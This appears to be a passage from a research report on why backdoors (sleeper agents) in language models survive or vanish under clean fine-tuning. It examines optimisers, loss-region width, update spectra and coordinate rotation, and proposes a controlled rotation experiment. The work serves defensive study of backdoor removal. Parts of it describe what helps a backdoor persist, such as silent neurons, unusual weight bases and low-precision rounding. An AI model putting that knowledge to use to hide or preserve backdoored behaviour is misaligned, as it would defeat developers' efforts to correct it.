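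A simpler explanation fits equally well. A low-rank backdoor changes the network in only a few directions, which makes it easier for a second adapter to cancel. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by installing backdoors of the same rank, with $A$ frozen either at random directions or at individual coordinates, and comparing how long they last.

Removing weight decay from the installation runs had no noticeable effect. The researchers had reasons to think weight decay might make a backdoor harder to remove, by spreading it over more parameters, or easier to remove, by keeping the weights close to their harmless starting point. But the change from 0.01 to 0 was too small to test either idea, because at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, a decay of 0.01 shrinks a weight by only 0.03 per cent in a thousand steps.

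Comparing triggers gives a rough test of whether dormant neurons protect hidden behaviours. A meaningless tag should activate neurons that are inactive on ordinary text, while a meaningful trigger, such as a request to tell the user how much the model hates them, uses features that ordinary text also activates. If dormancy were the main protection, behaviours with meaningless tags should last longer, but the researchers found no significant difference. The most durable behaviours were those whose trigger was an explicit request for the behaviour, such as a request to mention cats. Following ordinary instructions requires the same features, so clean training should tend to preserve them.

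Removal training also does not always erase what a model learned last. The researchers trained Llama-8B on the MMLU test answers, then applied pirate training to all its weights, and the model kept most of what it had memorised. They caution that memorising answers may need only small changes to the weights, which could make the answers easier to keep than a complex behaviour.

Other patterns seen in the 70B models did not hold in the follow-up. Beyond a certain point, longer installation stopped making the behaviour more robust. In a separate test on Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were mostly more robust when both installation and removal used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, but at $5\times10^{-5}$ size made no difference. The result of comparing optimisers at one learning rate could also change at another.

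Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how easily researchers can interpret a model organism depends strongly and unpredictably on the training method, even among models that show the behaviour equally often. Mixing the unwanted behaviour into the original post-training often made models harder to interpret than adding it in a separate stage afterwards. Neuron alignment may also depend on the training method. If so, measuring it in one sleeper agent would reveal little about a behaviour that a model acquired during its main training.

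## Two other explanations: the width of the low-loss region and the spectrum of the update

The sleeper agent trained with SOAP may have outlasted its Adam counterpart for reasons unrelated to coordinates. A backdoor might survive because it works throughout a wide region of weights and fine-tuning doesn't move the model out of that region. Its survival might also depend on the update's spectrum, which describes how many directions the update is spread over. Rotating a model changes neither the width of the region nor the spectrum of a given update, so these explanations predict different results for fine-tuning a rotated model than neuron alignment does.

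### The width of the region

Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is the loss on triggered inputs when the attacker's chosen answer counts as correct. It stays low for as long as the backdoor works. An experimenter can measure the width of the low-loss region by adding random noise to the weights and recording how much $L_b$ rises. If $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ is small,

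$$\mathbb{E}\,[L_b(\theta+\sigma z)] - L_b(\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_b)$$

where $H_b$ is the Hessian of the backdoor loss and its trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H_b)$ adds up the curvature in all directions. A small trace means a wide region. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (2026) perturbed the weights of backdoored language models and found that the backdoor loss often stays low only in a narrow, sharp region.

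Fine-tuning moves the weights in a particular direction, so the width along that direction matters most. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, examined it in image classifiers. They fine-tuned backdoored networks on clean data, drew a straight line from the original weights $\theta_0$ to the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$, and continued it to twice that distance:

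$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 + t\,(\theta_1-\theta_0), \qquad 0 \le t \le 2$$

For three of the four attacks, the backdoor loss was still low at $t = 1$, where fine-tuning had stopped. A little further along the line, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the backdoor rate fell, while the clean loss hardly changed. Wei and colleagues use the term "backdoor region" for the area in which the fine-tuned model remained. If the backdoor loss starts at a minimum, it rises roughly with the square of the distance from that point.

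The distance-driven detoxification defence pushes selected weights as far as possible from their original values while keeping the clean loss below a limit. On CIFAR-10, it left a backdoor rate of 0.2 per cent for the Blended attack and 1.3 per cent for LF, compared with 96.1 and 78.4 per cent after plain fine-tuning. Clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of plain fine-tuning's.

This success is weaker evidence for the width explanation than the experiment along the line. Multiplying all the weights of a classifier's last layer by ten moves them far from where they started without changing which class scores highest, so Wei and colleagues held the size of the selected weights fixed. At a fixed size, the weights farthest from the original are the original weights with every sign reversed. Wei and colleagues selected only the linear layers, and the only linear layer in a ResNet-18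 is the final classifier. Their method therefore pushes the classifier's weights towards their negatives and makes the other layers adapt. Min and colleagues similarly made the other layers adapt by randomising the last layer and freezing it.

Wei and colleagues also tested backdoors in flatter regions, which generally survived plain fine-tuning better. The effect was clearest for BadNets, whose trigger is a small patch on the image. But the flatter versions of the Blended attack survived somewhat less often than the ordinary version.

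Rotation leaves the trace and the eigenvalues of $H_b$ unchanged, but Adam's path still depends on the basis. Suppose that Adam moves every weight by the same amount $s$, some up and some down. If the signs are as good as random, the backdoor loss rises on average by $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_b)$ in every basis. The most it can rise is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\sum_{i,j}\left|(H_b)_{ij}\right|$$

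which contains the same basis-dependent sum that Xie and colleagues used for the training loss. Width alone therefore predicts that a model and its rotated copy lose the backdoor equally fast, provided their weights move equally far. A consistent difference would mean that Adam's steps line up better with the steep directions of the backdoor loss in one basis than in the other.

### Fine-tuning with the natural gradient

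The natural gradient rescales directions, as Adam does, but it takes them from the model's predictions and not from the stored weights. It uses the Fisher information matrix, an average over examples of the outer product of log-probability gradients:

$$F = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\nabla\log p(y|x)\;\nabla\log p(y|x)^\top\big], \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha F^{-1} g_t$$

If you rotate the weights by $R$, then $g$ becomes $Rg$ and $F$ becomes $RFR^\top$, so the step rotates with them:

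$$(RFR^\top)^{-1}Rg = R\,F^{-1}g$$

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) proves a more general result, that the path stays the same under any invertible affine change of coordinates. Bakman and colleagues made equivalent networks diverge under gradient descent by stretching their weights, but with natural gradient this stretching also makes little difference. *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (2018) explains that a natural-gradient step keeps equivalent networks equivalent to first order, while an SGD step does not.

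Unlike Adam, SGD neither depends on the coordinate basis nor rescales directions. The natural gradient helps separate these two differences because it rescales directions without depending on the basis. If it removes a backdoor that SGD leaves in place, then rescaling can matter even without basis dependence.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, tried this on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a clean set one per cent the size of the training data. Their method trains only the last layer, which has 5,120 weights, so the full matrix $F$ is small enough to handle. The Adam runs apparently also trained only the last layer. The table gives backdoor rates in per cent, all of which started at 100.

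| Fine-tuning | BadNets | Blended | Trojan | Dynamic | SIG | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 97.7 | 94.8 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 95.9 |
| SGD, last layer, 2,500 epochs | 82.3 | 7.1 | 86.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| Natural gradient, last layer, 100 epochs | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| SGD, all layers, 100 epochs | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The loss Karim and colleagues minimise includes a penalty that does depend on the basis, because it uses only the diagonal of $F$. Removing it changed backdoor rates by at most one percentage point across seven attacks, so the penalty does not explain the result.

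With the other layers frozen, the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is convex, so SGD cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum when it trains this layer alone, contrary to what Karim and colleagues argue. It is more likely that SGD makes slow progress. The natural gradient divides by the curvature, so it corrects all the directions in use at a similar rate, including those that SGD barely changes. The long SGD runs fit this explanation, since further training alone removed some of the backdoors.

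A direction that no clean image uses should stay protected. With about 500 clean images, $F$ has rank at most 500 and no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix. The resulting method still treats all rotations and reflections alike, so it leaves the response to an unused direction unchanged, as SGD does.

These results show that a method can remove backdoors efficiently without using stored coordinates. They are weaker evidence about why Adam failed, because the natural gradient differs from Adam in strength as well as in basis. It applies the full inverse of $F$ and takes no square root. The natural gradient also reduced clean accuracy more. For BadNets, clean accuracy fell from 93.0 per cent to 88.3 per cent under the natural gradient and to 91.5 per cent under Adam. Karim and colleagues do not compare how far each method moved the weights.

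Distance could also explain why studies of SGD disagree. Fine-tuning all layers left a Blended backdoor rate of 4.8 per cent in Karim and colleagues' study, 82.2 per cent in Zhu and colleagues', and 96.1 per cent in Wei and colleagues'. But clean accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points in the first study and only 0.7 in the last, which suggests that the networks in the first study moved much further.

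Karim and colleagues explain backdoor removal in terms of sharpness, the opposite of width, but they measure the sharpness of the clean loss. For BadNets, the largest eigenvalue of the clean loss's Hessian fell from 574 to 2.8 under the natural gradient, but was still 556 after SGD briefly trained the last layer. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues found in a follow-up, *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), that clean networks settle in smoother regions than backdoored ones. Their theorem gives a higher upper bound on sharpness for a backdoored model than for a clean one, which does not prove that the backdoored model is sharper. A model in a sharp region of the clean loss can also be in a wide region of the backdoor loss, and that width would help a backdoor survive.

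### The spectrum of the update

The spectrum of an update $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix is its list of singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$. One measure of how widely it is spread is the stable rank:

$$\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2+\cdots}{s_1^2}$$

A stable rank of 1 means the whole update lies in one direction, and the maximum stable rank means all directions have equal strength. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by a rotation on either side does not change its singular values.

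Adam can nevertheless produce updates with different spectra in different bases. Take a gradient for a 2 by 2 matrix and write it in two bases, the second turned by 45 degrees on both sides:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.505&0.495\\0.495&0.505\end{pmatrix}$$

Adam's sign-based first step is proportional to the identity matrix in the first basis, which gives it a stable rank of 2, and to a matrix of ones in the second, which gives it a stable rank of 1. Muon's step has a stable rank of 2 in both bases.

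Under the spectrum explanation, therefore, rotation can change how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning with Adam only by changing the spectrum of the updates. Two rotations that produce equally concentrated updates should have the same effect, even if one spreads the backdoor over many more neurons. Under Muon, rotating the matrix should have no effect apart from rounding error.

The evidence linking spectrum to behaviour comes mainly from *Evil Spectra* (2026), which tested several optimisers on several models from the open Qwen3 family. The rate of misaligned behaviour varied about sevenfold with the optimiser, and the study linked misalignment to LoRA updates concentrated in a few directions. *Evil Spectra* measured how models acquire a behaviour and how the behaviour spreads, but did not test whether later training erases it.

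Applying the idea to persistence takes a further argument. Suppose that a fine-tuning update has a fixed total size and a random orientation. For a layer with $n$ inputs and a trigger direction $u$ of length 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W u\rVert^2 = \frac{s_1^2+s_2^2+\cdots}{n}$$

For a randomly oriented update, the average disturbance does not depend on how the total is divided among the singular values. A concentrated update disturbs a few triggers strongly and many others very little, while a flat update of full rank disturbs them all equally. Flattening should therefore make removal more predictable but no stronger on average. In real updates, however, the main directions come from the clean data, and flattening strengthens the minor ones, where a backdoor is more likely to lie.

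### Comparisons of Muon with Adam

Researchers disagree about whether the exact shape of an optimiser's update matters. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) introduces an optimiser called Kaon, which keeps the gradient's singular directions but replaces its singular values with random noise. Kaon trained small GPT-2-style models about as well as Muon. If random values work, Muon's flat spectrum cannot be the reason for its speed. But like Muon, Kaon does not single out the stored coordinates, so the result does not show that the basis is unimportant. Singh's estimate that broken symmetry causes only about 30 per cent of Adam's excess error in matrix sensing is more relevant to whether the basis matters.

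*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) provides qualified evidence that geometry matters. In matrix sensing, gradient descent with steps as long as Muon's did not reproduce Muon's behaviour. Muon achieved a lower loss than AdamW on a small language model, but AdamW did better on a small vision transformer.

Training speed could also hide differences in what the models learn. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with Muon performed better on corrupted images and text, and adapted better to new tasks, than those trained with Adam. The Muon-trained models' activations also spread over more directions.

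Comparisons of how much models forget during fine-tuning are more relevant to persistence, although they measure ordinary knowledge and not backdoors. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 to 600 million parameters and fine-tuned them in about 29,000 runs. Muon's models offered the better trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old knowledge when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW's did once there was enough, even though Muon still had the lower pretraining loss. On a set of maths questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 training tokens per parameter in the smallest models and at 10 in the largest.

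They explain the reversal with a ratio computed from the model's logits:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{correct logit} - \text{mean of the wrong logits}}{\text{standard deviation of the wrong logits}}$$

A higher ratio went with greater resistance to random noise in the weights, so the optimiser may affect forgetting by changing the width of the low-loss region. An experimenter could compute the same ratio on triggered inputs, counting the backdoor's answer as correct.

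Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, varied the optimiser in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters, choosing at random between a Muon step and an AdamW step, and tested seven probabilities in each stage. More Muon during fine-tuning generally caused more forgetting, while more Muon during pretraining reduced it. The second finding is hard to reconcile with Li, Gai and colleagues' results, because these models had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, past the point where AdamW overtook Muon in the 600-million-parameter models. However, the fine-tuning data differed, and Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting at a single learning rate, not over the whole trade-off.

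Beyond these separate effects, models forgot less when both stages used the same optimiser. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports the same advantage for full fine-tuning. If backdoors are forgotten like other knowledge, a defender might remove more of an Adam-trained backdoor by switching to Muon. Such a result would not be evidence for neuron alignment, because the switch changes both the updates' spectrum and their dependence on the basis.

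It may also change how far the model moves. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with Adam, and found that on mathematics Muon caused more forgetting than Adam even though the model learned the new task less well. Measured by cosine distance, Muon moved the model 5.6 to 7.4 times as far from its pretrained structure as Adam did on maths and code, but less far than Adam on commonsense tasks.

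Width does not seem to account for the whole gap between the two optimisers. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) combined Muon with perturbations that steer training towards flatter regions. The perturbations reduced forgetting only moderately, and AdamW still kept more of the original knowledge. In a GPT-2-sized model, the average loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning was 3.30 for AdamW and 3.37 to 3.42 for the Muon-based methods.

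## Rotating a backdoored model to test the claim

If a backdoor's alignment with individual coordinates affects its survival, rotating the model before clean fine-tuning with Adam should change how much of the backdoor remains. No published study appears to have tried this on a backdoored model. The components needed for the test already exist, including exact rotations of transformers, optimisers that work in rotated coordinates, and public backdoored models.

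### The closest published experiment

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rotated parts of a language model before training it further, but the model had no backdoor and they did not measure whether any behaviour survived. They studied reinforcement learning that rewards results a program can check, such as correct answers to maths problems. Different runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. In one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 55 to 60 per cent of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance.

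To test whether the starting model's structure determines where training updates land, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing its function. They rotated the value and output weights in both layers and also reordered the attention heads in one. A head's value matrix $W_V$ determines what it copies from each token, and its output matrix $W_O$ writes the result back to the residual stream. After training, the updates' overlap with those from the original run fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the pretrained model's geometry determines where updates land.

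If $W$ becomes $RW$, SGD's update $\Delta W$ becomes $R\,\Delta W$, whose large entries have no reason to be in the same positions. The positions of the large entries in the stored matrices would therefore overlap less even under an optimiser that kept the two copies equivalent, so lower overlap does not show that the optimiser treated them differently. Undoing the rotation first and comparing $\Delta W$ with $R^\top \Delta W_{\text{rotated}}$ would be more informative. With SGD and the same batches, these two updates would match apart from rounding error.

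The experiment suggests where to look for alignment. The weights that changed most often formed stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and along the columns of the output matrices. Each stripe corresponds to one of a head's internal coordinates. For value and output weights, the architecture treats these coordinates alike, so pretraining may have made some of them special.

### Rotating the stored weights

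Adam takes different paths when it trains a model and a copy with a rotated residual stream. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) treats this difference as noise because the two models compute the same function before training. The backdoor test would show whether the difference is just noise or whether one basis consistently preserves more of a hidden behaviour.

In most current models, normalisation gets in the way of an exact rotation. A common version divides the stream vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

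$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

A rotation leaves $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ unchanged, but the gains $\gamma$ apply to individual coordinates. The experimenter can fold them into the next matrix, set the gains to 1, and then rotate:

$$W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,R^\top$$

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. The experimenter can move that subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream.

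Folding the gains into the weights rescales the weights, which changes the path of fine-tuning even under SGD, so the unrotated copy needs folded gains too. The gains must then stay frozen at 1 during fine-tuning. A trainable gain scales each coordinate separately, so the rotated and unrotated copies could learn different adjustments and diverge even under SGD. If the model uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, folding the final gain also requires separate input and output vectors in each copy.

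*Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (2024) gives an algorithm that rotates a whole transformer into a standard orientation. It chooses a rotation for each block from the eigenvectors of products such as $W^\top W$, and adjusts matrices on the paths around the blocks to convert between coordinate systems. If the eigenvalues are distinct, two rotated copies of one model should end up with the same weights apart from sign flips, which don't affect how Adam trains the model. A defender who applied this algorithm before fine-tuning would then remove any protection an attacker had given a backdoor by publishing the model in an unusual basis.

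Value and output weights allow a separate rotation inside each head. If $a_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, the head's output is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(W_O R^\top)(R W_V)\,x_j$$

Query heads that share a value head must all use the same $R$. An experimenter can apply this rotation to a single layer, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues did, to find out which layers matter.

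Queries and keys can be rotated much less freely. Rotary position encoding turns each pair of a head's coordinates by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. A rotation preserves every attention score only if it turns each pair within its own plane. A head with 128 coordinates therefore has 64 free angles, compared with 8,128 for an unrestricted rotation. Models that also normalise queries and keys with learned gains restrict the choice further.

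The nonlinearity prevents hidden neurons from being rotated arbitrarily without changing the model's function. Function-preserving rotations can therefore test whether a backdoor depends on particular coordinates of the residual stream or of an attention head, but not whether it survives because a few hidden neurons implement it.

### Rotating only the optimiser's coordinates

To test hidden neurons, an experimenter can leave the network unrotated, rotate the gradient before Adam uses it, and then rotate Adam's step back, as Maes and colleagues did when training from scratch. This works for any group of weights. If $G$ is the gradient matrix for weights that read from the residual stream, passing $GR^\top$ to Adam and multiplying its step by $R$ gives the same path as fine-tuning the function-preserving copy, provided the gains are folded and frozen. Running both versions once is a good check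 on the code.

Whether Adam moves a silent neuron's weights depends on which weights the rotation mixes. If it mixes only the weights leading into that neuron, their gradients stay at zero and Adam does not move them. If it mixes weights of different neurons, every rotated coordinate receives some of the active neurons' gradient. Adam's step in those coordinates has a part perpendicular to the gradient, and rotating the step back spreads this part over all the weights, including the silent neuron's. Using the estimate for off-gradient drift in a layer with 4,096 inputs, each silent weight would move by about $0.6\alpha$ per step.

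Under neuron alignment, the choice of basis should matter most for a backdoor in silent neurons, whose gradients are zero. In the standard basis, only weight decay changes such a backdoor, while in a basis that mixes neurons, Adam disturbs it at every step. The prediction may reverse for neurons with tiny but nonzero gradients, because Adam gives them nearly full steps in the standard basis. An experimenter should therefore measure how many of the backdoor's neurons are silent before predicting which basis preserves it better.

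The extra computation is modest. Rotating one side of an $m \times n$ gradient and rotating the step back takes about $4mn^2$ operations, while the forward and backward passes through that matrix take about $6mnT$ for a batch of $T$ tokens. The rotations therefore add a fraction $2n/(3T)$, or 14 per cent for a stream of 4,096 coordinates and batches of 20,000 tokens. Mixing hidden neurons takes more computation because there are usually more of them than stream coordinates.

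### Two bases for installation and two for removal

Rotating only the removal stage cannot show where any alignment between the backdoor and the coordinate basis came from. The backdoor might line up with the architecture's neurons, with coordinates that pretraining favoured, or with the coordinates of the optimiser that installed it. A two-by-two design helps to separate these explanations. The experimenter installs the backdoor with Adam in either standard or rotated coordinates, then fine-tunes on clean data with Adam, again in either set of coordinates.

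An experimenter can install the backdoor in a rotated basis using OrthoAdam, an optimiser from Kaul and colleagues. Unlike SOAP, OrthoAdam keeps a fixed random basis throughout training, so the experimenter knows which coordinates it uses.

Let $y_{SR}$ be how much of the backdoor survives after installation in standard coordinates and removal in rotated ones, and define $y_{SS}$, $y_{RS}$ and $y_{RR}$ in the same way. The main comparisons are

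$$\text{removal effect} = \tfrac12\big[(y_{SR}+y_{RR})-(y_{SS}+y_{RS})\big]$$

$$\text{interaction} = (y_{SS}+y_{RR})-(y_{SR}+y_{RS})$$

The interaction is positive if a backdoor survives better when removal uses the coordinates in which the optimiser installed it. To test this, $y_{RR}$ must use the same rotation at both stages. A fifth group should use one random rotation for installation and a different one for removal. If matching coordinates matter, this group should resemble the two mismatched groups. If it resembles $y_{RR}$ instead, the interaction depends on using some rotation at both stages, whether or not the rotations match.

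| Result | Most likely reading | What to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The removal basis matters equally for both installations | The backdoor lines up with hidden neurons or with coordinates that pretraining favoured | Rotated Adam learned less, moved the weights less, or produced updates with a different spectrum |
| Survival depends on whether installation and removal used the same coordinates | The installing optimiser aligned the backdoor with its own coordinates | The fifth group does not behave like the mismatched ones |
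| The installation basis matters equally for both removals | Installation changed the backdoor's strength or width | The backdoors had different losses on triggered inputs at the start |
| Neither basis matters | Width matters more than alignment, or rotation left the update's relevant spectrum unchanged | The test was too weak, or the backdoor rate stayed near 0 or 100 per cent |
| The same difference appears with SGD or Scalar-Adam | A coding error or rounding produced it | None of the readings above applies until the error is fixed |

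Comparing rotations of different parts of the model can show whether a removal effect depends on hidden neurons or stream coordinates. If rotating the stream alone changes survival, the backdoor depends partly on stream coordinates. If only rotations that mix hidden neurons have an effect, neurons are the better explanation. The experimenter should also record the stable rank of each update and include some runs with Muon, whose path does not change when a matrix is rotated on either side.

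*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* provides public models with backdoors that Adam installed in the standard basis. An experimenter could fine-tune these in both bases, so half of the design needs no new installation. The other half requires new backdoors, but the shortest installation in that study used 100,000 examples and 37 million output tokens on the 8-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to repeat several times.

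Full-weight pirate training at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ would be useful for removal on that model because it halved the backdoor rate, which leaves room for a rotation to raise or lower it. This training damages the model too much to represent realistic removal, but it could show whether rotation has any effect. Removal should train all the weights, since LoRA's random starting matrix hides much of the alignment.

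Adam's running averages must start from zero in every group when removal begins, because an experimenter cannot convert the old averages of squared gradients to the new coordinates.

### Controls

A rotated run differs from an ordinary one in several ways besides the basis, so the test needs controls. Those that take the least compute detect errors. Rotation should make no difference with SGD, Scalar-Adam or Xie and colleagues' AdaSGD, and a signed permutation should make no difference with Adam. Noise twins show how much of any remaining difference could come from rounding.

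A more demanding control uses Adam-p, an optimiser that Singh built to move gradually from Scalar-Adam to Adam. It replaces Adam's denominator with

$$\big(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon\big)^{p}\,\big(\bar s+\epsilon\big)^{1-p}$$

where $\bar s$ is the square root of the mean of $\hat v$ over all the weights. At $p=1$ this is Adam, and at $p=0$ it is essentially Scalar-Adam. In Singh's matrix-sensing problem, the recovery error generally fell as $p$ did. In the backdoor test, any difference between bases should shrink as $p$ falls and disappear at zero. If it does not, coordinate-wise scaling is not the cause.

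The experiment also needs a control in which the model learns an ordinary skill instead of a backdoor. For instance, the experimenter could teach the model a made-up cipher, fine-tune it on data that contain no ciphers, and test how well it still decodes the cipher. If rotation changes the survival of the cipher skill and the backdoor equally, the result concerns forgetting in general and would give no reason to treat hidden behaviours as special. It could still support neuron alignment, since the cipher skill may also rely on neurons that clean data don't activate.

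The test should also include a backdoor that a rotation mixing neurons is certain to affect if the reasoning about silent neurons is right. In a small ReLU network, an experimenter can build a trigger detector by hand out of neurons that never fire on the clean data. Adam in standard coordinates should leave the detector's own weights unchanged apart from weight decay, and so should Adam with a rotation that mixes only the weights leading into each neuron. A rotation that mixes neurons should disturb the detector. If the experimenter cannot detect a difference in this small network, a null result on a language model is very weak evidence against the claim.

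### Comparing runs at equal clean loss

Rotated Adam usually learns more slowly, so comparing runs after equal numbers of steps would be unfair. One of Singh's results shows how comparing an unfinished run with finished ones can mislead. With a constant learning rate, Signum stalled at a recovery error of only 0.009, before it had fitted the measurements. With a decaying learning rate, it fitted them within the usual number of steps, and the error was 0.445.

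The experimenter should therefore save many checkpoints of each model during removal and compare checkpoints with equal loss on held-out clean data, using both the backdoor rate and the probability the model assigns to the backdoor response. These checkpoints would also reveal a backdoor that disappears and returns.

Runs with equal clean loss can still differ in other ways. If rotated Adam takes more steps to reach a given loss, its weights have had more time to drift at random. It would help to also compare the runs at equal distance from the starting weights and at equal damage to other abilities. If the rotated model keeps more of its backdoor in all three comparisons, slow learning is an unlikely explanation.

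### Rounding in low precision

Rounding can mimic the effect the experimenter is looking for. Many training programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a stored weight changes only if the update is at least about half that gap. For a weight of 0.02 the gap is about $1.2\times10^{-4}$, so a full Adam step at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ is too small to change it. Unless the program also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, steps of that size can change only weights smaller than about 0.008.

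This threshold applies to each stored weight separately, so it depends on the basis under every optimiser, including SGD. It also protects concentrated backdoors more than spread-out ones. If a trigger detector relies on one weight of 0.5, an update must reach about 0.002 to change it, which is a hundred times the size of a full Adam step at this learning rate. If a function-preserving rotation spreads that weight over 4,096 coordinates, it contributes about 0.008 to each, and far smaller updates can alter it. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models correspond to the same features as the outlier activations, so rotating the stream would remove some of this protection in real models too.

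Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights during training prevents small steps from vanishing, because they can add up before the program rounds them. But saving the rotated model in bfloat16 still causes rounding errors. The typical error on a weight of 0.02 is about $3.5\times10^{-5}$, which is larger than one full Adam step and about 350 times the perturbation in Singh's standard noise twins. A suitable noise twin would have the same damage, which the experimenter could produce by rotating the model, rounding it, rotating it back, and rounding it again.

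Singh built and applied the rotations for the GPT-2 experiments in 64-bit precision and fine-tuned in 32-bit. A backdoor experiment on a small model could do the same. For larger models, rotating only the optimiser's coordinates avoids much of the rounding problem, since both groups then store the same starting weights in the same basis. Rounding can still erase small updates, so the 32-bit copy of the weights remains necessary.

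### How small the effect could be

Rotating the residual stream will probably have little or no effect on whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. Elhage and colleagues' models with rotated streams trained about as well as an ordinary one, and Singh could merge rotated and unrotated copies of GPT-2 without loss. Drift calculations for a single layer also suggest that Adam disturbs a behaviour aligned with one weight at most moderately more than a behaviour spread over thousands, provided that the one weight receives gradients. Rotations that mix hidden neurons are more likely to produce a visible difference, but only if the backdoor uses neurons that are almost completely silent.

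A small effect needs many runs to detect. Suppose that backdoor rates vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs that differ only in their random seeds. To detect an effect of size $\delta$ with 80 per cent probability at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each of the four groups needs roughly

$$n_{\text{removal}} \approx \frac{7.8\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}, \qquad n_{\text{interaction}} \approx \frac{31\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

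If $\sigma$ and $\delta$ are both 10 percentage points, the experiment needs about 8 runs per group to detect the removal effect and 32 to detect the interaction. Detecting an effect of 5 points would take four times as many. The true variation is unknown, but the sleeper-agent replications suggest it is not small, so a pilot study should measure it first.

Testing each model on more prompts would not make up for too few runs. With 1,000 triggered prompts, the random choice of prompts already adds less than 2 percentage points of error. Each run also needs its own random rotation, because a single rotation could be unusually good or bad for a particular backdoor. Installation needs to be repeated too, because ten removal runs from one installed backdoor are weak evidence of how the installation basis affects backdoors in general.

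The interaction may also be small because the backdoor mostly builds on features that Adam has already shaped. Installing it in rotated coordinates would then change its alignment very little. Measuring the kurtosis of the activation change that the trigger causes, before any removal, would show whether the two installations produced different alignment. If they did not, the missing interaction would not count against the hypothesis.

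### From installed backdoors to ordinary behaviours

Rotation may affect a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training differently from a backdoor installed in a few thousand steps. The effect could be larger, because the behaviour has had much longer to align with Adam's coordinates. But the behaviour may also share more features with ordinary text. Clean fine-tuning would then give its neurons regular gradients, and silent neurons would offer little protection in any basis.

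An experimenter could study this without installing anything by using Kaul and colleagues' pretraining method. They would pretrain pairs of models, one with Adam and one with OrthoAdam, choose a behaviour that both models learned from rare text, such as writing in an uncommon verse form, and fine-tune both on data that never call for it. Pretraining would replace installation in the two-by-two design. If coordinates affected the survival of this behaviour but not of installed backdoors, a likely reason would be that installation was brief.

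A rotation test that uses supervised fine-tuning might also give a different result from one that uses reinforcement learning, which matters for developers who rely on reinforcement learning to remove unwanted behaviour. In the models that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues examined, supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6 and 19 per cent of the stored weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 per cent unchanged. Much of that difference disappeared when they raised the learning rate enough for small updates to register. Reinforcement learning also tended to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's main directions, while supervised fine-tuning changed them more.
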